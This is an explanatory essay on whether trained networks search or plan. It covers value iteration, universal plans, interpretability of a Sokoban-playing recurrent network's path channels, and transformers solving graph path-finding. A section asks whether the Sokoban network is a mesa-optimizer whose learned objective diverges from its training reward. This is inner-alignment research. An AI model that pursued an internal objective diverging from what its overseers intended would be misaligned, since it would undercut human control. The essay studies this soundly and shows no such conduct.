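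Textbooks call hill climbing search, presumably because it still generates candidates, evaluates them and uses the results to choose the next step. If hill climbing counts as search, gradient descent is harder to exclude, since it also improves a single point step by step. The remaining difference is that gradient descent calculates the direction of improvement from the slope instead of generating and comparing neighbouring points.

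### Value iteration updates everything

Value iteration departs from the checklist in the opposite way. It has no current node at all, and works on every state in the problem. For shortest paths, let $d_k(s)$ be the estimated distance from state $s$ to the goal after $k$ sweeps through the states. The goal always has distance 0, and every other state starts at infinity. If every edge costs 1, each sweep computes

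$$d_{k+1}(s) = \min_{s'} \bigl[\, 1 + d_k(s') \,\bigr]$$

for all states except the goal, where $s'$ ranges over the states one edge away from $s$. A state with no outgoing edges keeps its infinite distance. On the six-node graph, the estimates develop like this:

| | S | A | B | C | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0 |
| After sweep 2 | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | 1 | 0 |
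| After sweep 3 | 3 | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | 1 | 0 |

A fourth sweep changes nothing. The distance to G is now infinite from A and 2 from B, so an agent at S goes to B, and the same comparison takes it on to D and then G. The algorithm only updated six numbers. It never stored S-B-D-G as a candidate path or compared it with S-A-C.

Within a sweep, each new estimate depends only on estimates from the previous sweep, so suitable hardware could compute all six at once. The number of sequential steps is then the length of the longest of the shortest paths, which is three here. If a program instead overwrites each estimate immediately and updates D, B and S in that order, it finishes in one sweep. In this example, the control rule affects only how quickly value iteration finishes.

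Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is a standard introduction to reinforcement learning, define planning as any computational process that "takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy" (quoted in course slides from McGill University, 2026). A model predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and a policy specifies what to do in each state. Earlier McGill slides (2022), also based on the textbook, list both heuristic search and dynamic programming, the family that includes value iteration, as methods of state-space planning.

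The essential part of the definition is the use of a model. An agent could learn the same six distances by wandering around the graph many times and recording how long each trip to G took. It would then behave exactly like the planning agent, but it would have learned from experience rather than planned, because it never used a model to predict anything. We cannot tell from the finished table of distances whether the agent planned or learned from experience.

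Value iteration updates every state, which is feasible for a small maze but infeasible for chess. A network that solves small grids or graphs could therefore plausibly be using it, while a chess network that planned would have to select which positions to consider.

### Plans stored as tables

Once value iteration has finished, an agent can store the best action for each state and discard the model. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed controlling robots in roughly this way. His planner received a goal but no starting state, so it had to work out reactions in advance for the situations the robot might meet, rather than a single sequence of actions. For the six-node graph, a universal plan would contain the instructions "at S, go to B", "at B, go to D" and "at D, go to G", and would report failure at A and C. If somebody moves the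 robot from D back to S, it looks up S and goes to B again.

A planner searched for these reactions beforehand, but the robot doesn't search while it acts. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes this as trading storage space for response time. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the robot does no decision-time planning, because it doesn't predict and evaluate future actions when choosing its next one.

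Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that the storage would be impossibly large. Suppose a robot has $n$ sensors that each read 0 or 1, and must make one yes-or-no decision. There are $2^n$ situations and therefore $2^{2^n}$ possible universal plans. By Ginsberg's count, there are at most $16^g (g+n)^{2g+1}$ ways to build a circuit of $g$ logic gates. For nearly all plans, 60 gates are too few with 10 sensors, and even 30,000 are too few with 20. Ginsberg conceded that an agent could prepare for all reasonably likely situations, but thought it would have to do some reasoning when something unexpected happened.

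Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count concerns arbitrary functions, and that by the same reasoning vision would be impossible, because an image has so many pixels. Useful functions have structure that a small circuit can exploit. Ginsberg had argued that stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" would defeat universal plans, because they would have to cover more than $9!$ (about 363,000) situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead for a harder version of the task, copying a given stack in a scene of 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ possible configurations.

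Blockhead's central system has 152 gates and directs a simple visual system with five movable markers that keep track of places in the scene. The program marks the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table and puts the block in place. Then it moves the first marker up by one block and repeats the routine. This works in every configuration. Blockhead looks for blocks in the scene, but it has no model of the world and never predicts the result of a move. No planner prepared its routine either. Chapman wrote the program in a day, and any search for a working routine was his.

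Schoppers also answered the objection about size. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994), he calculated that universal plans for stacking $N$ blocks grow only as $N^3$, although the number of situations grows roughly as $N^N$. The plans stay this small because they use variables, which let one instruction apply to any block that fits.

Such savings have limits. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved that for some classes of planning problem, no universal plan can be small, fast and certain to reach the goal whenever that is possible. Here "small" and "fast" mean that size and running time grow only polynomially with the problem. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes, does not collapse, as most theorists believe. The result covers any mechanism of that size and speed, including a neural network. As the problems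 grow, a modestly sized network that answers in a few passes must fail on some of them whether or not it searches, so those failures alone are not evidence against search.

The task is easy in principle if we give up either small size or speed. One can build a gigantic decision tree that holds the right action for every state, or run a complete planner at every step and carry out only the first action of the shortest plan it finds. Both are universal plans, which are usually defined as functions from situations to actions. They can choose the same action in every state, even though only the planner searches while acting.

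An agent that replans at every step has to find the shortest plan each time to be sure of reaching its goal. In a version of Jonsson and Backstrom's example, an agent starts one plan by switching a light off. At the next step it finds the light off and starts a new plan by switching it on. Every plan would reach the goal if carried out, but the agent flips the switch forever. An agent can therefore behave aimlessly even when its search is competent at every step.

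In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished reactive plans that specify an action for every situation from those that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He thought both sides could accept this distinction. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues partly resembles the second kind, because its weights preserve the results of Stockfish's searches in a form that generalizes to new positions.

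### What the borderline cases leave standing

The table compares these methods by what each does while it is running.

| Method | Works out results of possible steps | Evaluates those results | Compares alternatives | Stores alternatives for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Solving the equation | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hill climbing | yes | yes | yes, among neighbours | no |
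| Value iteration | yes | yes | yes, at every state | no |
| Universal plan (as a table) | no | no | no | no |
| Blockhead | no | no | no | no |

The first four are methods that Newell and Simon, or the textbooks, count as search or planning. All four work out where possible steps lead and evaluate the results, and the evaluation affects the answer. They therefore keep, at least loosely, the checklist's operators, transition model, and goal test or evaluation. Only the equation example lacks comparison, and Newell and Simon thought it an odd case. It seems reasonable to require comparison when asking whether a network searches, as long as one states that this departs from Newell and Simon's definition.

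The frontier, the tree and the fixed order of exploration are not essential. They are largely ways to organize computation on a serial machine with limited memory. But the frontier also keeps A* from missing solutions, and value iteration avoids missing them on a finite graph by covering every state. Hill climbing does neither, and it got stuck at A. If a network rarely misses a solution even when the most promising first step leads to a dead end, researchers should investigate how it does so.

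Every row where search takes place also has discrete states, because people wrote all of these programs and gave each state its own symbols or its own place in memory. These examples therefore cannot show whether a system could search without storing states as separate items.

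## Are there states and operators in a network that plays Sokoban?

The search programs described so far have discrete states because their programmers built them in. Researchers can check whether states and operators also appear in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a small warehouse, even though nobody built them into it. They have studied one type of Sokoban network for several years, first by observing its play, then by using probes, and finally by examining its weights.

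### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor squares with one agent, some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The agent moves up, down, left or right. If it steps into a box, it pushes the box one square further, if nothing blocks the way. The level is solved when every box is on a target. Because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level may be unsolvable.

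This fits the classical description easily. A state is the position of the agent and of every box, the operators are the four moves, and the goal test checks whether the boxes are on targets. The levels in these studies mostly have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. Even without any walls inside that area, one level has at most

$$\binom{64}{4} \times 60 \approx 38 \text{ million}$$

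states, few enough for an ordinary search program to store. Larger levels quickly become much harder. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that later researchers analysed. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, the layer applies kernels, which are 3-by-3 blocks of weights, to the activations at that square and its eight neighbours. It uses the same kernels at every square.

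The most closely studied version runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. If $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at step $t$, $s_t$ stands for the activations of all three layers, and $f$ is one run through the layers, then

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

The activations after the third tick determine the move and remain available at the next step. A kernel reaches only neighbouring squares, so most information travels one square per layer, although a separate connection broadcasts averages and maxima across the whole board.

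Guez and colleagues trained the DRC by model-free reinforcement learning, giving it rewards for its moves but no transition model or planning procedure. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, the network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

### Evidence from thinking time

In the 2019 study, Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach. They didn't look inside the network, but tested it for three abilities one would expect of a planner: coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. They were wary of definitions of planning that depend on the mechanism, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

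After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. Several networks modelled on planning algorithms did worse. One that simulates sequences of moves solved 84%, one built like a search tree solved 57%, and one built like value iteration solved 56%. The DRC's performance also fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes after it had trained on levels with four. But a feed-forward network with no planning machinery solved 96% of the standard levels, so a high score on them is weak evidence of planning.

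In the experiment that attracted the most attention, Guez and colleagues made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept receiving the same picture. Waiting raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5%. A recurrent network without the board-shaped layers did not improve with waiting.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% from six such thinking steps and a slight decline beyond 16. Without these steps, on levels that it needed them to solve, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes.

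The researchers also noticed that early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When they forced six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of these early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with an equally long wait, the agent followed the same route afterward for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these networks replaced many of their circling steps with standing still. Some cycles may be accidents, but most seem to have given the network useful computing time.

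A stored table is a poor explanation for all this, because looking up a move takes the same time on every board. But many other procedures would fit. For example, value iteration also gives better answers after more sweeps, and hill climbing reaches better states after more steps. The number of thinking steps the network needed on a level did not correlate with the number of nodes that A* expands on it, which suggests that different levels are hard for the network than for A*. This is some evidence against the network running A*, but a search with a different heuristic could produce the same mismatch.

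### Plans made of arrows

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a DRC they had trained. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Unlike older definitions of decision-time planning, theirs doesn't require an explicit world model, so the network can make its predictions in any way.

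They first had to guess what form a plan would take. What happens on a Sokoban square depends mainly on the squares next to it, so they expected the network to store its plans square by square. They defined two concepts for each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether a box will be pushed off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If we draw the values for boxes as arrows on the board, a plan to push a box two squares right and then one square down appears as two right arrows followed by a down arrow.

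Linear probes could decode both concepts from the network's activations. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at one square in one layer, but they did far better than probes given the picture of the board instead. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store each arrow at the square it belongs to. Together, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, but they also contained errors, mostly about how the agent would walk when it wasn't pushing anything.

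In 1,000 levels, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and read the plan after each tick. Over those ticks, the decoded arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well. Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the network saved at different points in training. The versions that represented the arrows more accurately tended to gain more from thinking time. This fits the idea that the network works on the arrows while it waits, but training could also improve both abilities by making the whole network better.

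To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set the agent chose its own path, and in the other it chose a path for a box. They made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors of similar size from random probes.

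| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes gave erratic results, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points in their success rates for the agent's route, so the exact size of each gap means little. The trained probes were consistent and did better in every layer. The researchers only blocked the short route and added one arrow, and in the examples they show, the network produced the rest of the long route itself. The network therefore seems to use the arrows to build the rest of its plan, and not only to record a decision it has made elsewhere.

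These levels were simple. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult levels from a standard collection, and changing an arrow for a box redirected the box as intended in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck, the figure was 82.5%. Changing the arrows for the agent's own movement worked far less often, in 7.1% of cases by the first measure and 20.7% by the second.

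Bush and colleagues thus have good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. Their evidence that it evaluates plans comes mostly from watching individual plans change. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor. Pushing it there would have cut the agent off from another box and its target, and within a few ticks the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one was rerouted to another target. When the researchers added a wall in the middle of a level, the plan changed to go around it.

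We would expect such revisions from a system that predicts consequences, but they show only that one plan replaced another, not that the network compared the two. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also saw plans change, but they found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC did not search, which they defined as generating several plans and selecting the best.

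### Path channels and missing boards

The next study reached a different view because it examined the weights themselves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, took the network from the 2024 study and inspected all 96 of its channels, 32 in each layer. They sorted them as follows:

| Channels | Number | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares that a box will leave in a particular direction |
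| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in a particular direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in all. They contain the arrows that the probes had detected. If the channel for "push right" is active on three squares in a row and the channel for "push down" is active on the next, the plan is to push a box right three times and then down.

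Sometimes one square needs two arrows, for example when one box will cross it going right and another will later cross it going down. The network handles this with short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then appears in a short-term one.

To find out where the network stores its plan between moves, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of selected channels. They replaced the channels' activations with those the network would have produced if it had started afresh on the previous picture. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Part of this gap comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore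 carries most of its plan from one move to the next in the path channels, though the other channels also carry some useful information.

They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves. Editing the two kinds of next-action channel worked in 98.9% and 99.7% of cases, which is unsurprising because these channels lie just before the network's output. Editing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, which is more informative because these channels hold the plan itself. Editing the agent-movement channels worked in 53.2% of cases, partly because these channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also counted moves when it was.

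The first classical criterion is a set of discrete states. When a conventional Sokoban program considers a push to the right, it stores the resulting board, with the box one square further on and the agent behind it. Nobody has found such boards in the DRC. The network receives the current board at every tick, but it stores the future as moves attached to squares, worked out separately for each box. A researcher can follow these moves to reconstruct the board as it would be ten moves later, but there is no evidence that the network does so.

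This difference matters when boxes get in each other's way. Suppose box A has to move before box B can pass. In a conventional program, B's path is clear on the board that results from moving A. A set of arrows for each box does not by itself show which box must go first, and the division into short-term and long-term channels gives only a rough order. The DRC does switch between boxes during a level, sometimes pushing one, then another, then the first again, but Taufeeque and colleagues say their account does not explain how or when it switches. With 21 channels still unlabelled, the network may hold more information about future positions than anyone has found, perhaps in a form that doesn't look like a board.

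### Kernels that extend a path

The first arrows appear at the start of a level, when the kernels that process the picture detect boxes and targets and activate the path channels on a few squares nearby. This produces short pieces of path that lead away from boxes and into targets. Other kernels then lengthen these pieces one square at a time.

A simplified formula shows the idea. Let $r_x$ be the activation for "push right" at square $x$ of a row, and $d_x$ the activation for "push down" at the same square. If we leave out turns and the many gates and channels over which the real network spreads the work, one update looks roughly like this:

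$$r_x \leftarrow \phi\bigl(a\,r_{x-1} + b\,r_{x+1} + c\,r_x - k\,d_x + s_x\bigr)$$

The weights $a$, $b$, $c$ and $k$ are positive, and $\phi$ keeps the result within bounds. The term with $a$ extends a path forward, since a box pushed right from square $x-1$ arrives at $x$ and can continue. The term with $b$ extends a path backward, since a box that leaves $x+1$ to the right may have come from $x$. Through the terms with $c$ and $k$, a direction strengthens itself and weakens the competing direction. The term $s_x$ collects signals from the board, including negative ones that stop a path at a wall or a target.

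Other kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight. Paths for all boxes grow at the same time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when two pieces meet, the network has a complete route. Bush and colleagues had already inferred this bidirectional search from the way the decoded arrows spread, and the kernels show how it happens.

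Taufeeque and colleagues compare these kernels to a transition model, which is partly right. A classical operator for pushing a box to the right takes a complete board, checks that the push is possible and returns a new board. The corresponding kernel takes an activation at one square and returns an activation at the next. It does encode the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and the signals from walls rule out some impossible moves. Other kernels copy a box's path into the agent's channels, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand. But none of the kernels identified so far produces the complete board that results from a push.

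The kernels also seem to apply when one of the conditions for a push is not met. Bush and colleagues gave their network levels with boxes and targets but no agent. No push is possible without an agent, so a program that checked its operators properly would generate nothing. The network still drew routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels these later faded. Yet in ordinary levels, the same network abandoned routes because the agent could not reach the side of the box it would have to push from. The network must therefore take the agent's access into account somehow, but the extension kernels alone do not explain how.

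Taufeeque and colleagues offer another mechanism as evidence for a transition model. After the agent moves, kernels detect its new position and delete the arrow it just followed. This keeps the plan up to date, but it isn't a prediction, because the network receives the new board before it deletes the arrow.

Better support comes from an experiment that repaired one of the network's failures. The researchers replaced the network's last stage, which accepts only boards of the original size, so that they could test larger levels. The network solved a maze-like level at 20 by 20 squares but failed on versions of 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. The path activations weakened with every square, and the paths died out before they could meet. According to the paper's appendix, multiplying the weights that maintain and update the layers' activations by 1.2 kept the paths from dying out, and the network solved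 the 40-by-40 level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations on other squares changed chaotically.

The successful repair supports the diagnosis that long paths fade. It is weaker evidence about the particular kernels, because the researchers scaled many weights together, and scaling only the kernels of the path channels was less effective. They also found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

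### Dropping one path and choosing another

The extension kernels also remove paths. In the 20-by-20 level, a path growing backward from the target reaches a junction and continues straight up, because the kernels for going straight are stronger. It turns at a wall and then runs into a second wall, where the activation becomes strongly negative. The kernels pass negative activations along a path just as they pass positive ones, so the path weakens all the way back to the junction. The path can then grow in the other direction, and it meets the path coming from the box.

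When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this kind of change in 512 levels, when part of a plan was about to disappear next to a negative activation. The change preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the other roles of negative activations in short-term channels, such as choosing between directions.

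This choice is easiest to see when a box and its target are at opposite corners of an open rectangle. The box can go down then right, or right then down, and the two routes are equally long. Both appear in the path channels at the same time. On the box's square, the activations for "down" and "right" suppress each other, as in the term with $k$ above, and the slightly stronger one wins within about two steps. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes remained.

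The 2024 study found neither simultaneous plans nor a way of deciding between them, but these are examples of both. The network compares the strengths of two directions on one square, whereas a conventional program would compare the scores of the two complete routes. The DRC has no single number for a route, because activations keep influencing each other in both directions along a path until they settle.

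Taufeeque and colleagues regard these activations as similar to a value function, which estimates how good a plan or position is. They have good reason to, because information about a dead end travels back along a path, much as a low score travels back up a game tree, and because the strength of the activations determines which path the network keeps.

The resemblance to a value estimate does not extend to path length. Training penalized the network 0.1 per step, so a correct estimate would be lower for a longer route. The researchers started the network with two partial routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and one 7 squares long, each missing two squares before the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was still missing two, the network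 kept the shorter one. It kept whichever route reached the target sooner and more strongly, regardless of total length.

In normal play, the network does usually find short routes, because paths start from nothing and grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first. Breadth-first search similarly finds shortest paths by reaching nearer states first, without comparing path lengths, so ignoring length is no reason to deny that the DRC searches. It does mean that the activations don't estimate cost, as $g$ and $h$ do in A*, or future reward. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward during training, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network has information about length but doesn't use it to choose a path.

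### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, and therefore that mesa-optimizers exist. Their group had already called the network one before anyone knew the mechanism, in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post about the replication that describes its own investigation of the planning effect as "black-box". Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective, so no amount of evidence about thinking time could have justified the label. The label also fits poorly with the 2024 study's finding that the network probably did not search.

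The 2025 paper first appeared with "learned search" in its title, but a later version replaced this with "planning", which is the safer word. The network builds a representation of its future moves before it acts, then improves it and follows it, and interventions support each of these claims. Whether it also searches depends on how complete the alternative plans must be. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2024 that competing plans may be partial, and by that standard the two routes around the rectangle qualify. An appendix to the 2025 paper sets a more classical standard with four components: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic that decides what to expand, and a value function that makes the final choice. The DRC has at least rough counterparts of the last three. Its counterpart of the state representation is the weakest, because it keeps track of paths and not of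 the situations they lead to.

A mesa-optimizer must also have an explicit objective, which is harder to find in the DRC. The entity channels represent where the targets are, but not a preference for having boxes on them. That preference seems to be built into the kernels, which start paths at boxes and targets and stop them when they arrive. The activations rank competing paths, but the same process that draws the paths also produces the ranking. A programmer can find and replace a chess engine's evaluation function, but nobody has isolated a part of the DRC that could be replaced in this way. The network therefore meets the requirement only if we accept the path activations as an explicit objective.

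Taufeeque and colleagues accept them, and point out that the learned values then differ harmlessly from the training reward because they leave out path length. A simpler reading is that the network's search is flawed. An A* program whose heuristic overestimates some distances also sometimes returns a longer route than necessary, and we would normally call that a flaw in how it searches rather than conclude that it had a different goal.

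## Can a network have a frontier without a list of nodes?

The nearest thing to a frontier in the Sokoban network is a set of partial routes. Path-finding in graphs allows a more direct check. The prompt lists every edge, so researchers can work out which nodes a search should have reached at each stage and look for them in the activations. But finding those nodes doesn't show that the network uses them as a frontier. A classical program that drops a node from its frontier may miss the only route to the goal, and removing a node from a network's frontier should be able to cause the same failure.

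### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to find paths in binary trees of 16 nodes. Each prompt lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, then the goal, which is always a leaf, and then the root. The network must produce the path from the root to the goal, one node per pass. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the entire correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

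The network works backward from the goal, which involves no choices because each node in a tree has only one parent. Working forward from the root would be a search problem, because every fork has two branches. In the first layer, an attention head copies the source of each edge onto the token for its target, so that one token holds the complete edge. The same layer copies the goal to the last token of the prompt. In each later layer, what Brinkmann and colleagues call a deduction head locates the edge that leads into the most recently found node and adds that edge's source to the last token. On the six-node graph from the earlier sections, which is a tree, the second layer would add D, the third B and the fourth S. The network could then output B as the first step from S.

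The researchers tested this account on pairs of trees that had the same node at a given height above the goal. They replaced the relevant head's output on one tree with its output on the other. If the head writes only the name of that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the most that five deduction heads can climb, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, which is good evidence for this account of the algorithm.

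The algorithm has states and an operator, but its frontier would never contain more than one node. Like Newell and Simon's linear equation, it fails any definition of search that requires a comparison. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the same shortcut in transformers that write out their steps. These transformers trace the path from the goal back to the root, then reverse it.

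To reach goals more than five edges away, the network also copies other nodes of the tree into "register tokens", which are tokens with no further use, such as commas, and climbs from those nodes at the same time. Suppose that the last token holds the path B→C→G and a register token holds A→E→B. Both paths include B, so the network can join them and move up several levels at once. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' activations with those from other trees, the predictions did not change for goals up to four edges away, hardly changed at five, and changed considerably beyond that.

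These stored pieces are somewhat closer to a frontier, because the network prepares several and may need only some. But it extends them all and uses the ones that connect, rather than picking one to extend next.

If this also fails, the last two layers use a rule of thumb. They favour children of the current node that have children of their own, because a leaf that isn't the goal can't lead to it. The rule checks only one step ahead, so it would not help at S in the six-node graph, where A and B both have a child.

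### Every vertex at once

In a general graph, working backward doesn't remove the choices, since several edges may lead into the same node. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and must output the next node on a path to the goal.

Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, one or two steps of look-ahead are usually enough to choose correctly, and a network trained on such graphs did poorly when more steps were needed. The researchers therefore built a "balanced" set in which every depth of look-ahead was equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 vertices each, was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

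They proposed that the network uses a method called path merging. Each vertex has a token that stores the set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer enlarges these sets by combining them. In an idealized version, let $R_0(v)$ contain $v$ and the vertices one step away. Every merge then computes, for all vertices at once,

$$R_{k+1}(v) = \bigcup_{u \in R_k(v)} R_k(u).$$

If $R_k$ covers everything within a certain distance, $R_{k+1}$ covers twice that distance. On the six-node graph, the sets grow like this:

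| Vertex | From the edge list | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S, A, B | S, A, B, C, D | S, A, B, C, D, G |
| A | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| B | B, D | B, D, G | B, D, G |
| C | C | C | C |
| D | D, G | D, G | D, G |
| G | G | G | G |

After one merge, the set for S contains everything within two steps, and after two merges it contains G. The first move should be B, because B's set contains G and A's doesn't. Breadth-first search needed five expansions in a row to solve this problem, and value iteration needed three sweeps.

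The method saves sequential steps but not total work, because every merge updates all six vertices, including dead ends. It can search in parallel because the prompt already provides a token for every vertex, whereas Newell and Simon thought no real machine had the resources for this kind of search. Like value iteration, the method would not work for chess.

To check whether trained networks do this, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer or later attention. For each important weight, they altered vertex names and positions in the prompt to find out what information it depended on. They then reconstructed how information flowed through the network on 2,000 inputs. They counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the path to the goal, an unbroken chain of merges carried its information to the last token. They could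 explain almost all inputs in the trained networks, but not in an untrained control network.

The analysis discards any attention that is neither a merge nor a copy from a vertex reachable from the start or the goal. It can show that merging takes place, but it can't rule out other heuristics, which Saparov and colleagues acknowledge the network may also use. They also found that many merges did not combine the largest sets available. The network had more layers than it needed, so training did not require it to double the distance every time. This may explain why a network trained on look-ahead of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 but no more.

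"Reachable set" describes something the network stores and uses, but "frontier" is harder to justify. After one merge, the set for S contains A, whose successor is already in the set, and D, whose successor is not. A classical program would have only C and D on its frontier, but the set does not mark this difference. The network does not seem to need this distinction, because an attention head can find a suitable partner by attending to a token whose set overlaps with the current one. A reader can work out the frontier from the sets and the graph, but the network does not have to record it separately.

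The study also shows that an algorithm can be hard for a network to learn even when the network has ample capacity to implement it. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell close to zero, and making the networks larger did not reliably help. The networks were tiny and trained only on graphs, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

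Writing out the search didn't solve the problem either. In one version, the network alternated between selecting a visited vertex that still had an unvisited child and naming one of those children. This is very close to the classical frontier algorithm, and the researchers controlled the size of the frontier in the training data. But the prompt contained only the graph and the edges visited so far, so the network had to work out the frontier again at every step, and training still became harder as the graphs grew.

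### A frontier in one vector

A network can also explore a graph without giving each node a token. In 2024 Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which lets a language model take extra steps without writing words. The model takes its final activations at the end of the prompt and feeds them back in as if they were the next token. Each vector produced this way, called a continuous thought, can be the sum of vectors for several nodes, whereas a written token can name only one.

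Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that this is enough for a parallel search. In their task, the network receives a directed graph, a root and two candidate nodes, and must say which candidate can be reached from the root. Let $\mathbf{u}_v$ be the vector for node $v$, with all these vectors perpendicular and of length 1, and let $V_c$ be the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the root. The researchers constructed a two-layer transformer whose thought number $c$ is exactly

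$$\mathbf{t}_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} \mathbf{u}_v.$$

The first layer again collects the two ends of each edge in one token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose source it contains and adds that edge's target. An MLP then removes weak noise and makes all the weights equal. With S as the start node in the six-node graph, the first thought is the sum of S, A and B divided by $\sqrt{3}$. The second adds C and D, and the third adds G. To answer, the network adds both candidates to the last thought. If the candidates are G and some unreachable node X, G is then present twice and X once, so the network answers G.

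By the theorem, one fixed set of weights works for every graph up to a chosen size if the number of thoughts is at least the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. The best known method for written reasoning in a transformer of fixed depth takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

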